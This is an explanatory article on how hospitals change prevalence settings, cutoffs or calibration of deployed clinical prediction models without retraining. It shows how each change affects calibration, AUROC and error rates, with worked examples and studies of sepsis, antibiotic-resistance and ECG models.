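# Adjusting a deployed decision-support system locally without retraining: what happens to its validated performance

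## What operators can change and what validation covers

An AI decision-support system uses facts about a person to estimate how likely some condition or outcome is, and recommends an action when the estimate is high enough. The best-documented examples come from medicine, where hospitals use such systems to identify patients who may have cancer or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The developer, the organisation that builds the model, fits the model's internal numbers, called weights, to past cases. It then validates the model by testing how well it performs on other cases. The operator, the organisation that runs the system, often leaves the weights alone but can change local settings, meaning anything it can alter without changing the weights.

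For example, a hospital might buy a tool that estimates the probability that a newly admitted patient has a certain condition. The developer validated the tool on patients of whom 20% had the condition, but at this hospital the share is 10%. An administrator enters the local figure in a field provided for it, and every estimated probability drops. Some months later, the records department renames several diagnosis codes without considering the tool. The model then no longer receives information about an earlier illness for some patients, and only their probabilities change. Neither change alters the model's weights, but the two differ in whether the developer's validation figures still describe the tool.

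### From a patient's record to an alert

The model is a fixed calculation that combines inputs such as age, blood pressure and previous diagnoses into a single score. In many models the score is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the condition. For example, a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4 and a log-odds of about −1.39. The system converts the score to a probability and alerts if the probability reaches a cutoff.

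A terminology mapping is a table, applied before the model runs, that links an organisation's own codes or words to the concepts the system uses. If the mapping misses an input, the model receives that input as absent or as a default value. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of intensive-care mortality whose inputs had to be mapped for databases from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The Swiss database lacked five of the model's 16 inputs, so the researchers filled the gaps with constants. Every Swiss patient got a chronic-illness score of 5.78, the average in the American database used to train the model. When run with its original weights, the model therefore could not distinguish a Swiss patient with several chronic diseases from one with none.

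A setting for prevalence, the share of the people assessed who have the condition, usually adds a constant to every patient's log-odds after the model has run, and the cutoff is applied last. The setting therefore requires the system to produce a probability, which some systems do not. The sepsis model of Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes this score as a measure of relative risk "although not an absolute probability". Each health system picks its own alert threshold on the score, but an operator cannot adjust the score for prevalence in this way until someone has worked out what probability each value corresponds to.

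Some tools include the base rate in their calculation. CanRisk, a web tool for breast and ovarian cancer risk, uses Swedish cancer incidence rates when a user has set Sweden as the default country, and keeps that setting between logins, according to CanRisk's *Can I specify default settings for the proband's country of residence* (the proband is the person whose risk the tool computes). Users can also replace the assumed sensitivity of each genetic test with their own figure. The tool prints the values it used alongside the result, according to CanRisk's *How can I change the genetic test sensitivity?*, so a later reader can at least see which assumptions produced a given risk.

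### How to measure what the tool does

Suppose the tool assesses 10,000 patients, 2,000 of whom have the condition (a prevalence of 20%), and alerts when the predicted probability is 0.30 or more.

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,304 | about 1,070 |
| No alert | 696 | about 6,930 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition for whom the tool alerts, here 65.2%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition for whom it stays silent, here 86.6%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right: 1,304 out of roughly 2,370, or 55%. (The example is artificial. It assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, with centres 1.5 standard deviations apart, and that the probabilities are correct.)

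The error profile goes beyond these totals to cover the rates and kinds of missed cases and false alarms at the cutoff in use, overall and by subgroup. A sensitivity of 65.2% could be the average of 80.4% in one half of the cases and 50% in the other, and a hospital would want to know whether its older patients were in the half with the lower sensitivity.

All of this depends on the cutoff, but discrimination, which is how well the model ranks people with the condition above people without it, does not. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. In the example it is about 0.86. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high even when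 the probabilities are useless. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though no patient would then reach the cutoff.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom the tool gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should have the condition. Two numbers roughly describe calibration. The average error compares the mean predicted probability with the share of people who have the condition, as a ratio or as an intercept on the log-odds scale. The slope measures the spread of the predictions and is the coefficient from a regression of the actual outcomes on the predicted log-odds. It should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. Bedford, Redfern and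 colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, give the example of a model that predicts almost 100% for patients of whom 75% have the outcome, and almost 0% where the true figure is 25%. The average prediction of such a model can still be correct, even though its high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. Even a good intercept and a good slope together do not guarantee correct predictions at every level of risk, so statisticians also plot the whole calibration curve.

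Neither discrimination nor calibration can substitute for the other. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in two million patients. The models had nearly identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. But at a risk cutoff of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while the model with the slightly higher AUROC overestimated risk and selected 206.

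### Four changes that are easy to confuse

People speak loosely of "adjusting" or "localising" a model, and the words can refer to any of the following.

| Change | What the operator has to supply | Ranking of patients | Errors at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| New assumed prevalence | One number | Same | Change if the cutoff stays put |
| New cutoff | A judgment about missed cases and false alarms | Same | Change |
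| Recalibration | Outcomes of local patients | Same | Change if the cutoff stays put |
| Retraining | Inputs and outcomes of many local patients | Can change | Can change |

Moving the cutoff is the simplest of these changes. It leaves every probability the same and changes only what the system does with it. If the hospital in the example lowers its cutoff from 0.30 to 0.20, the tool finds 1,547 cases, misses 453, and raises about 1,810 false alarms. Compared with the 0.30 cutoff, that is about three more false alarms for each additional case found. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example in a table, where one group of researchers tried two cutoffs on Epic's index of patient deterioration. At 41, sensitivity was 50% and 6% of alerts were right; at 54, sensitivity was 24% and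 14% of alerts were right. The AUROC was 0.80 at both cutoffs.

Which cutoff is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, so no statistic can settle the choice. Two hospitals can both be right to use different cutoffs for the same model. A cutoff of 10% for extensive surgery on a suspected ovarian cancer means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues reports that clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range for this cutoff at 5% to 40%.

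Entering a new assumed prevalence changes the probabilities based on a single number and an assumption about the patients it describes. Recalibration also changes the probabilities, but the operator uses observed outcomes from its own patients to refit the link between score and probability while the model stays fixed. The term is used inconsistently in the literature. Bedford and colleagues use "recalibration" for everything from re-estimating an intercept to refitting all of a model's coefficients, although refitting all the coefficients is in practice retraining.

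Entering a local prevalence can give very different results from recalibrating on local outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model of coronary artery disease that was developed at centres where 31% of patients had the disease and then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. An operator who knew only those two numbers would have raised every probability. The Innsbruck outcomes showed that the probabilities were already too high on average (an intercept of −1.04) and too extreme (a slope of 0.63), so raising them would have made the calibration worse.

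Recalibrating a model can also change its sensitivity and specificity at a fixed cutoff. The 2024 guidance tests ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. ADNEX ranked them well (AUROC 0.91), but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. At a cutoff of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without. After the researchers recalibrated it on the same women, the predicted probabilities rose and more women exceeded the cutoff, so sensitivity went up and specificity went down. The ranking of the women did not change. A hospital that recalibrates a model in this way and tells staff only that it is now "more accurate" has not told them to expect more alerts.

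Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can improve how the model ranks patients, which no prevalence or cutoff setting can do. Pardo and colleagues first ran their mortality model abroad unchanged, and in Amsterdam its AUROC was 0.489, no better than chance. After they continued training it on each hospital's data, the AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.986 on all the databases. Those figures are for the last 48 hours of each stay, when a death is easier to foresee, so they are weak evidence about early warning. A retrained model is also a new model, and the old validation does not cover it. Operators can easily miss this when the supplier offers retraining as one more option. Epic's customers can use its models as supplied or have them "localised" with hospital data, which for the sepsis model means giving the predictors new weights.

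Renaming diagnosis codes, which is not one of the four, changes the model's inputs but leaves the weights, the prevalence and the cutoff alone. It can therefore change how the model ranks patients, just as retraining can, without anyone intending it.

### A validation result belongs to a whole configuration

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes the term "validated" as ill defined and warns that people wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use. Hospitals also disagree on what it means. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* summarises interviews with 27 American healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations with third-party AI tools, 92% reported evaluating them. Some took validation to mean checking that a workflow functioned, while others took it to mean following accuracy, bias and drift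 over time. Only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment.

A validation study measures how a system with particular weights, settings and input definitions performs on a particular group of patients. If any of these changes, the published figures no longer describe the system in use, whose performance may be very similar or may differ.

Performance at the same cutoff can differ between patient groups. Patel and colleagues' table includes two studies of Epic's end-of-life index, both at a cutoff of 45. Among older adults in the south-eastern United States, of whom 2.7% had the outcome, sensitivity was 23% and specificity 98%. Among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, of whom 23.2% had the outcome, sensitivity was 63% and specificity 70%. A hospital that had read only the first study and then used the index in its cancer clinic would have expected false alarms for 2%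 of the patients without the outcome, but got them for 30%.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Epic's newer sepsis model across 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a cutoff of 14 and another needed 37. At the cutoffs that caught 60% of cases, the share of alerts that were correct ranged from 13% to 26% across systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. This variation can't all be attributed to differences between patients, because each system had already fine-tuned the model on its own records and was running its own version of the weights. That makes the effect of the patient population hard to isolate, but it strengthens the case against borrowing a cutoff from another health system, since that cutoff was set for different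 weights as well as different patients.

The same study shows how much validation can depend on which inputs are available. On the developer's advice, the researchers excluded scores from the first hour of care when no blood count was available yet, and with them the patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. The accuracy figures for Michigan therefore leave out nearly a third of the patients the tool is meant to find. That share would change if the laboratory returned blood counts sooner, even if no one changed the tool's settings.

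Clinicians can define the same field differently. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours in which the proportion recorded as using hormonal therapy varied from about 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, because the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* likewise found that differences in measurement between validation and use substantially influenced performance.

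Some validation results carry over much better than others, so the title of the 2023 paper overstates its case a little if it is read as saying that they never do. The paper's example is EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, which researchers followed through 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so its average prediction had gone from somewhat high to nearly three times the actual rate. Over the same period, its AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

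## Changing the assumed prevalence: the formula, calibration and error rates

When a model still ranks patients well but overestimates their risk, as EuroSCORE came to do, a prevalence setting can lower all the probabilities with a single number while keeping the patients in the same order. The calculation is exact if certain premises hold. Even then, a tool with correct probabilities can miss far more cases than it did in the developer's validation.

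### Deriving the correction

Bayes' rule describes how evidence changes the odds of a condition:

odds given the patient's inputs = likelihood ratio × odds in the population

The likelihood ratio is how much more common those inputs are among people with the condition than among people without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. If logit(p) stands for the log-odds of p, then

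logit(p) = log likelihood ratio + logit(prevalence)

This equation holds at the developer's site with the built-in prevalence, which is the prevalence that the model's probabilities imply. It also holds at the operator's site with the local prevalence. If the likelihood ratio is the same at both sites, subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

logit(new p) = logit(old p) − logit(built-in prevalence) + logit(local prevalence)

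The prevalence correction uses the old probability and two prevalences, and the operator can apply it without knowing how the model works internally.

Suppose a tool with a built-in prevalence of 20% gives a patient a probability of 0.30. The patient's odds are 3 to 7, or 0.43, and the population's odds are 1 to 4, so the patient's inputs have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. At a hospital where 5% of patients have the condition, the population's odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.09, which is a probability of 0.083. On the log-odds scale, the same calculation is −0.847 + 1.386 − 2.944 = −2.405. The change in prevalence lowers every patient's log-odds by the same amount, 1.558.

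A common shortcut is to multiply each probability by the ratio of the two prevalences, here one quarter. For this patient it gives 0.075, which is close enough to look right. For a patient at 0.90 it gives 0.225, while the correct answer is 0.65. The shortcut is so far off for the second patient because it discounts most of the strong evidence of illness, which remains strong even where the illness is rare.

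Elkan (2001) proved a version of the formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, while studying how a classifier should account for the costs of different errors. He pointed out that it relaxes a basic assumption of machine learning, that the training cases and the later cases come from the same population. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) derived the formula for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, and already called it "well-known". Their motivating example was the case-control study, in which researchers recruit as many sick people as healthy ones. A model fitted to such data behaves as if half of all patients were sick. Their own contribution was a way to estimate the new prevalence when it is unknown.

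An operator can also get the constant from outcomes rather than two prevalences. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a pilot group of local patients with known outcomes and picks the constant that makes the average corrected probability equal the share of the group who had the outcome. The change to the probabilities has the same form, but it is a recalibration, so it can also correct an average error unrelated to prevalence, like the one in Innsbruck.

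### What adding a constant cannot change

Adding the same number to every patient's log-odds keeps the patients in the same order, so the correction does not change AUROC. It also does not change which combinations of sensitivity and specificity are achievable, because any group of patients that a cutoff could select before the correction can still be selected by some cutoff afterwards.

The calibration slope, b in the regression

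actual log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

also stays the same. Adding a constant k to every prediction changes a to a − bk and has no effect on b. A slope of 0.7 before the correction is still 0.7 afterwards.

These guarantees apply only to the tool's performance on the same patients before and after someone changes the assumed prevalence. They don't guarantee that the local AUROC will match the one in the developer's validation study. That requires the model's inputs to have the same distribution among sick patients at both sites, and also among healthy patients. An operator who reads that the correction "does not affect discrimination" may think discrimination has been confirmed locally, when nobody has measured it there.

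Conversely, a method that only changes the slope can't correct for prevalence. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, brain scans and endoscopy. They developed each model with equal numbers of cases per class, then applied it to test sets in which the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method that divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, did not fix it. The error stayed close to zero across the range tested when they instead fitted a divisor and an added constant for each class together, using the developer's labelled cases reweighted to match the expected local prevalences. This method needed no labelled cases from the new site.

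The result supports the arithmetic but provides little evidence about real hospitals, because Godau and colleagues created their "new sites" by discarding cases from the same datasets. The sick and healthy groups were therefore the same by design. They still call validation on data from the new environment indispensable.

### Four premises

The correction gives the right probabilities if four things are true.

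The administrator must know the model's built-in prevalence, and the model must have been calibrated to it. Suppose the developer trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and never adjusted the output, but the administrator enters 20% as the built-in prevalence because that was the prevalence in the validation study. The patient at 0.30 then gets an adjusted probability of 0.083 instead of 0.022. Every low-risk patient's probability is nearly four times the correct value, even though the administrator entered the right local prevalence of 5%.

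Poor initial calibration can do more damage. An error in the log-odds keeps its size after the correction, but it can grow on the probability scale. For example, a model might predict 99% for a group of patients of whom 80% are ill. At 5% prevalence, the correction lowers the prediction to 95%, while the true share falls to 46%. The gap grows from 19 percentage points to nearly 50, even though the calculation is correct. According to Elkan, naive Bayesian classifiers tend to make errors of this kind because they usually rank cases correctly but push the probabilities towards 0 or 1. He recommends finding a suitable cutoff for them by experiment.

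Calibration can also be good on average but bad for a subgroup. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined predictions of death in hospital from APACHE IV, a widely used intensive-care score, in a public American dataset. The score ranked risk more accurately among African American patients than among Caucasian patients, but its probabilities were badly calibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. The sample was too small to generalise from. A single constant for the whole hospital can't correct this kind of pattern, because it moves both groups by the same amount.

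Operators often have little guidance on this. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 research works using the same image datasets explicitly mentioned recalibration.

The local prevalence must also be correct for the people the tool assesses. Entering 10% when the true prevalence is 5% gives the patient in the example a probability of 0.16 instead of 0.083. This error roughly doubles all the low probabilities, and checking the AUROC would not reveal it. A prevalence that is correct for a whole hospital can still be wrong for one of its wards. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the share of *E. coli* samples susceptible to the antibiotic ciprofloxacin ranged from 64.5% to 95.1% between hospital units. Small errors may be tolerable, since calibration stayed good when Godau and colleagues added random noise to the prevalences in their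 experiments.

The correction requires the stable-groups assumption, which is that people with the condition have the same distribution of model inputs at both sites, and so do people without it. This assumption allowed the likelihood ratio to drop out of the derivation. Flores and colleagues connect it to the direction of cause. If a disease produces the findings that the model uses, as pneumonia produces a shadow on an X-ray, then a site with more pneumonia has more such shadows, but the shadows need not look different. The assumption is less natural when the inputs precede the outcome, as when age and blood pressure are used to forecast a heart attack. A hospital may have more heart attacks because its patients are older. A model that uses age has then already raised their probabilities, and a prevalence correction would count the age difference twice.

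Finally, the inputs and the outcome must keep their meaning. If one hospital counts a case of sepsis from the first suspicion and another only from a confirmed diagnosis, their prevalences measure different things, and the difference between their log-odds has no clear interpretation.

### Correct probabilities with different errors

If all four premises hold, the corrected probabilities are exactly right. The tool's error rates can still change a great deal, because the tool now applies the same cutoff to different probabilities.

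The size of the change can be calculated from the earlier example of 10,000 patients, where the log likelihood ratio follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups, centred on +1.125 for people with the condition and −1.125 for people without it. At a prevalence of 20%, a probability of 0.30 corresponds to a log likelihood ratio of −0.847 + 1.386 = 0.539. A cut-off at that value gives the sensitivity of 65% and specificity of 87% in the original table.

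At 5% prevalence, a corrected probability of 0.30 corresponds to a log likelihood ratio of −0.847 + 2.944 = 2.097, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.67 on the old scale. A patient now needs much stronger evidence to trigger an alert. Only 26% of people with the condition reach 0.67 on the old scale, as do 2% of people without it.

The hospital can prevent this by applying the same correction to the cutoff. The cutoff then moves from 0.30 to 0.083, and the tool alerts for exactly the same patients as before the change. The table compares these two options with a third, in which the hospital raises the cutoff until 55% of alerts are correct, as at the developer's site.

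| Prevalence and cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, cutoff 0.30 | 65% | 87% | 696 of 2,000 | about 1,070 | 55% |
| 5%, cutoff left at 0.30 | 26% | 98% | 371 of 500 | about 150 | 46% |
| 5%, cutoff moved to 0.083 | 65% | 87% | 174 of 500 | about 1,270 | 20% |
| 5%, cutoff raised to 0.39 | 18% | 99% | 411 of 500 | about 70 | 55% |

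AUROC is 0.86 and the probabilities are perfectly calibrated in every row. An operator who monitored only AUROC and calibration would see no difference between a tool that misses a third of cases and one that misses four fifths.

Increasing the assumed prevalence has the opposite effect. At a hospital where 40% of patients have the condition, a cutoff left at 0.30 finds 85% of cases, but specificity falls to 68%. Staff there would probably complain about the false alarms. Staff at the 5% hospital might well be pleased, since alerts have become rare and nearly half of them are correct. The extra missed cases there are harder to notice because they produce no alerts.

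Sensitivity can also fall more for some patients than for others. Suppose a tool detects 80% of cases among younger patients and 50% among older ones, with scores that follow bell curves of the same width as before. Lowering the assumed prevalence from 20% to 5% again, with the cutoff unchanged, reduces these figures to about 42% and 15%. Younger patients with the condition were 1.6 times as likely as older ones to trigger an alert before the change and are nearly three times as likely after it, even though the change did not involve age.

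Godau and colleagues found a similar problem with published accuracy figures. They compared each model's accuracy, the share of all cases it classified correctly, on the development test set and on the imbalanced test sets, always assigning a case to its most probable class. Accuracy differed between the two by up to 0.18 without recalibration and by up to 0.41 with it. Recalibration improved the decisions but made the published accuracy a worse guide to the accuracy in use.

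### Choosing the cutoff after the correction

Whether the cutoff should move depends on why the hospital chose it in the first place.

If it came from a judgment about harm, it should stay where it is. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing, a false alarm has cost F and a missed case has cost M. An alert is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent, p × M, is at least the expected cost of alerting, (1 − p) × F. Elkan solves this for the probability at which the two are equal:

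cutoff = F / (F + M)

The formula has no separate term for prevalence because p already accounts for it. A cutoff of 0.30 implies that a missed case is 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that still believes this at 5% prevalence should keep the 0.30 cutoff.

With the cutoff at 0.30, sensitivity drops from 65% to 26%, but lowering the cutoff to 0.083 to keep the old sensitivity would be worse, by the hospital's own valuation, than switching the tool off. About 1,316 patients with corrected probabilities between 0.083 and 0.30 lose their alerts, and 197 of them (15%) have the condition. Finding those 197 would add about 1,119 false alarms, or 5.7 for each case, and the hospital has said that it would accept 2.3. If each missed case counts as 2.3 false alarms, the errors are equivalent to about 1,016 false alarms with the cutoff at 0.30, 1,676 with the cutoff at 0.083,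 and 1,167 with the tool switched off.

The argument assumes that the harm from each type of error stays the same, but it may change. If a ward receives far fewer false alarms, each one may be less of a burden because staff have more time to check it. In that case F has fallen, and the cutoff should fall too. This further change reflects a new judgment about harm, and the hospital should say so rather than present it as part of the prevalence correction.

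If the hospital has instead committed to a sensitivity, such as a screening protocol's requirement to find at least 65% of cases, the cutoff has to move to 0.083. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) proves the general result that rescaling scores without changing their order leaves the sensitivity and false-positive rate unchanged if the cutoff is rescaled in the same way. At a cutoff of 0.083, only 20% of alerts are correct. This cutoff also implies that a missed case is 11 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not the hospital holds that view.

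A site that promises a certain share of correct alerts needs a third cutoff. Pollanen calculates how well the risk tools that American courts use in pretrial detention decisions must separate two groups for their flags to be reliable. The relevant likelihood ratio here is that of the flag itself, sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. At a prevalence of 5%, it must be at least 19 for half the flags to be right. In the hospital example, it is 4.9 at the old sensitivity and about 16 when the cutoff stays at 0.30. Pollanen estimates that current pretrial tools reach about 2 to 6, so at a 5% rate of violent re-arrest, between 10% and 24% of their "high risk" labels would be right. Recalibrating the scores would not help, because it adds no information about who will offend.

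The hospital can't keep both 65% sensitivity and 55% of alerts being correct just by changing the settings. If the scores are bell-shaped, it would need a tool with an AUROC of about 0.95 instead of 0.86, which would take a different model or better inputs.

These choices also affect how an operator should read a before-and-after test. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) compares two models on diabetes data in which the prevalence rises from 21% in training to 50% in testing. The model with prior information built in scored better on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct, but only because the cutoff was kept at 0.5. When prevalence has risen, any model that gives higher probabilities will look better on F1 at that cutoff, even if it is no better at separating people with and without the condition. The researchers treat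 the improvement in measures that use the probabilities directly, without a cutoff, as the defensible result.

The same caution applies to the early experiments by Saerens and colleagues. They trained neural networks on three medical datasets with equal class sizes and tested them where the smaller class made up 20% of cases. Correcting the probabilities with the true prevalence raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders, and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. However, assigning every case to the larger class would have been 80% accurate, which is better than the corrected diabetes and liver models. On those two datasets, the correction improved accuracy largely by making the models choose the larger class more often. This is appropriate when both kinds of error are equally bad, but few hospitals would regard a missed cancer and an unnecessary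 check that way.

Godau and colleagues measured decisions by expected cost, which weights each kind of error by its cost and by how common each class is. Recalibrating for prevalence reduced expected cost by 25% on average. They gave every error the same cost, so this reduction means a quarter fewer errors in total. A hospital that assigns a different cost to missed cases would have to repeat the calculation with its own costs to find out how much it would benefit.

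### A prevalence field tested at unseen hospitals

ARMD-Predict is closer to a real operator's situation. Its models estimate, before the laboratory results arrive, whether an antibiotic will work against the bacteria causing a patient's infection. Doctors often have to choose a drug 24 to 72 hours before those results, and a wrong guess can leave the patient untreated or use a powerful antibiotic unnecessarily. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built the models from 7.5 million test results at four American academic medical centres. Their public web tool lets a user enter the local resistance rate, for example from an antibiogram, a hospital's table of how often its bacteria resist each drug. The tool then applies the correction derived above, with resistance as the condition.

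To test it, the researchers left out one medical centre at a time. They trained a model on data from the other three, recalibrated it on a separate portion of those centres' data, and applied it to the omitted centre. They then compared the predictions before and after correcting for that centre's resistance rate. They did this for 20 combinations of site and model.

They measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten equal bands, such as 0.2 to 0.3, and averaging the gap between predicted and observed rates across the bands. A value of 0.04 means predictions were off by about 4 percentage points on average.

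| Test | Combinations improved | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All site-model combinations | 15 of 20 | 0.044 | 0.033 |
| Prevalence at least 3 points from training | 4 of 5 | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| Simulated resistance rate of 40% | not applicable | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The first two rows give means and the last gives a median.

As expected, the correction helped most where there was a real difference in prevalence. The five combinations with a difference improved by 0.024 on average, and the other 15 by about 0.007, a figure calculated by subtraction. However, five is a small sample, and one of the five did not improve.

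In those five combinations, about three fifths of the original error remained after the correction. The entered prevalence can't explain this, because it was exactly right. The researchers used the resistance rate observed among the test cases, and they call this an "oracle-prevalence implementation", meaning one with perfect knowledge of the prevalence. Some of the remaining error may be chance variation in the bands, and some may reflect models that were imperfectly calibrated to begin with or patients who differed between centres in ways that a constant cannot correct. The results don't separate these causes.

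The simulated case shows a larger benefit because the researchers created a larger gap in prevalence. They resampled the predictions until 40% of the samples were resistant, while keeping the distribution of scores within the resistant and susceptible groups the same. The stable-groups assumption therefore holds for the simulated change, as it did in the image experiments. The result is good evidence that the correction can remove most of the error caused by prevalence alone, but it doesn't show how often prevalence is the only thing that differs.

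A real hospital would enter an antibiogram from one or two years earlier, and its result would probably be somewhat worse than the table shows. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues recommend that a future test fix the antibiogram period and the prevalence estimate in advance, then track the average calibration error and the slope as resistance changes. They label the prevalence field experimental and say that the web tool should not guide treatment.

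The study also shows why a tool's cutoffs need attention when someone fills in such a field. The researchers explored two cutoffs for each antibiotic. One identified infections for which a narrower drug would probably work, and at least 95% of those predictions had to be right. The other flagged infections for which a doctor should consider a broader drug, while flagging no more than 20% of the susceptible ones. The 20% limit is a false-alarm rate, so after a prevalence correction its cutoff must move by the same amount as the probabilities. The 95% target depends on prevalence itself, so its cutoff must be recalculated. For three of the antibiotic models, more than 95% of the bacteria were susceptible, so the tool could have met that target by recommending the narrower drug for everyone.

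## Finding the model's built-in prevalence and the local one

The researchers who tested ARMD-Predict knew the built-in prevalence because they had trained the models themselves, and they entered each hospital's exact resistance rate as the local one. Most operators have to find both numbers themselves, and the obvious source for either one can be badly wrong.

### Why the training prevalence can be wrong

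A model's built-in prevalence often differs from the share of people with the condition in its training data, because developers change it on purpose. When a condition is rare, a model can be highly accurate by predicting that nobody has it. To prevent this, a developer may give each sick person extra weight during training, or duplicate the records of sick people and discard some records of healthy people. Counting each sick person w times multiplies the odds of the condition by w. If 5% of the training patients have the condition, the odds are 1 to 19, and a weight of 19 makes them even. The resulting model has a built-in prevalence of 50%, although a description of its training data would give 5%.

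*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested a public model with this kind of mismatch. The model, EchoNext-Mini, uses an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) along with the patient's age, sex and a few measurements to give a probability for each of eleven heart conditions, and a twelfth for having at least one of them. Its developers trained it on patients at a New York hospital. Otabor and colleagues ran it with the same weights on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital who had an ultrasound scan of the heart within a year of the electrocardiogram, which provided the true answers.

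The table gives six of the twelve outputs. The "shift" in the last column is a correction explained below. The column is calculated from the remaining error that Otabor and colleagues report.

| Condition | Share of Boston patients who had it | Average prediction | Average prediction after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eleven | 47.2% | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Weak left ventricle | 16.0% | 39.9% | 21.6% |
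| Poor right-ventricular function | 5.8% | 35.6% | 11.3% |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 5.1% | 40.4% | 4.6% |
| Leaking pulmonary valve | 1.6% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.2% |

The prediction for having any of the conditions was about right, but the eleven separate predictions were far too high. By squared error, all eleven were worse than predicting the average risk for every patient. They still ranked patients fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.84.

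Otabor and colleagues traced the overestimation to the model rather than the new hospital by running the model on the developers' own test set of 5,442 electrocardiograms. Its average predictions there ranged from 26% to 40%, for conditions that 0.4% to 19.5% of the patients had.

The correction added the log-odds of each condition's training prevalence to every patient's predicted log-odds. The full prevalence correction also subtracts the log-odds of the built-in prevalence. Omitting that term is right only if it equals zero, which corresponds to a built-in prevalence of 50%. The shift therefore implies that EchoNext-Mini's built-in prevalence was about 50% for every condition, however rare.

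The model's weights support the same conclusion. Its last layer has a constant for each output, which Otabor and colleagues would expect to be near the log-odds of the training prevalence (−2.9 for a 5% condition). All twelve constants were within 0.05 of zero, even though the most common condition was over sixty times as frequent in training as the rarest. Balanced class weights would produce this pattern, but it doesn't prove that the developers used them.

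On the developers' test set, the shift reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 0.251 to 0.014 across the twelve outputs. In Boston the same average, calculated from the published results for each output, fell from 0.270 to 0.023. Calibration slopes hardly changed, as expected. For example, the slope for thickened heart muscle was 0.79 before and after the shift.

The shift used no outcomes from Boston, so it moved the probabilities towards the developers' prevalence and couldn't account for Boston's. Fluid around the heart was about half as common in Boston as among the developers' patients, and the shifted predictions for it were still more than three times too high. A leaking pulmonary valve was about four times as common in Boston, and those predictions became too low. Refitting each output on Boston outcomes removed both errors and brought the slopes close to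 1.

A settings screen would not reveal this problem. Suppose a hospital has the same prevalence as the training data, and an administrator enters the training prevalence as the built-in one. Both fields then contain the same number, so the correction is zero, and the tool keeps giving patients an average 40% risk of a narrowed aortic valve when about 5% have one.

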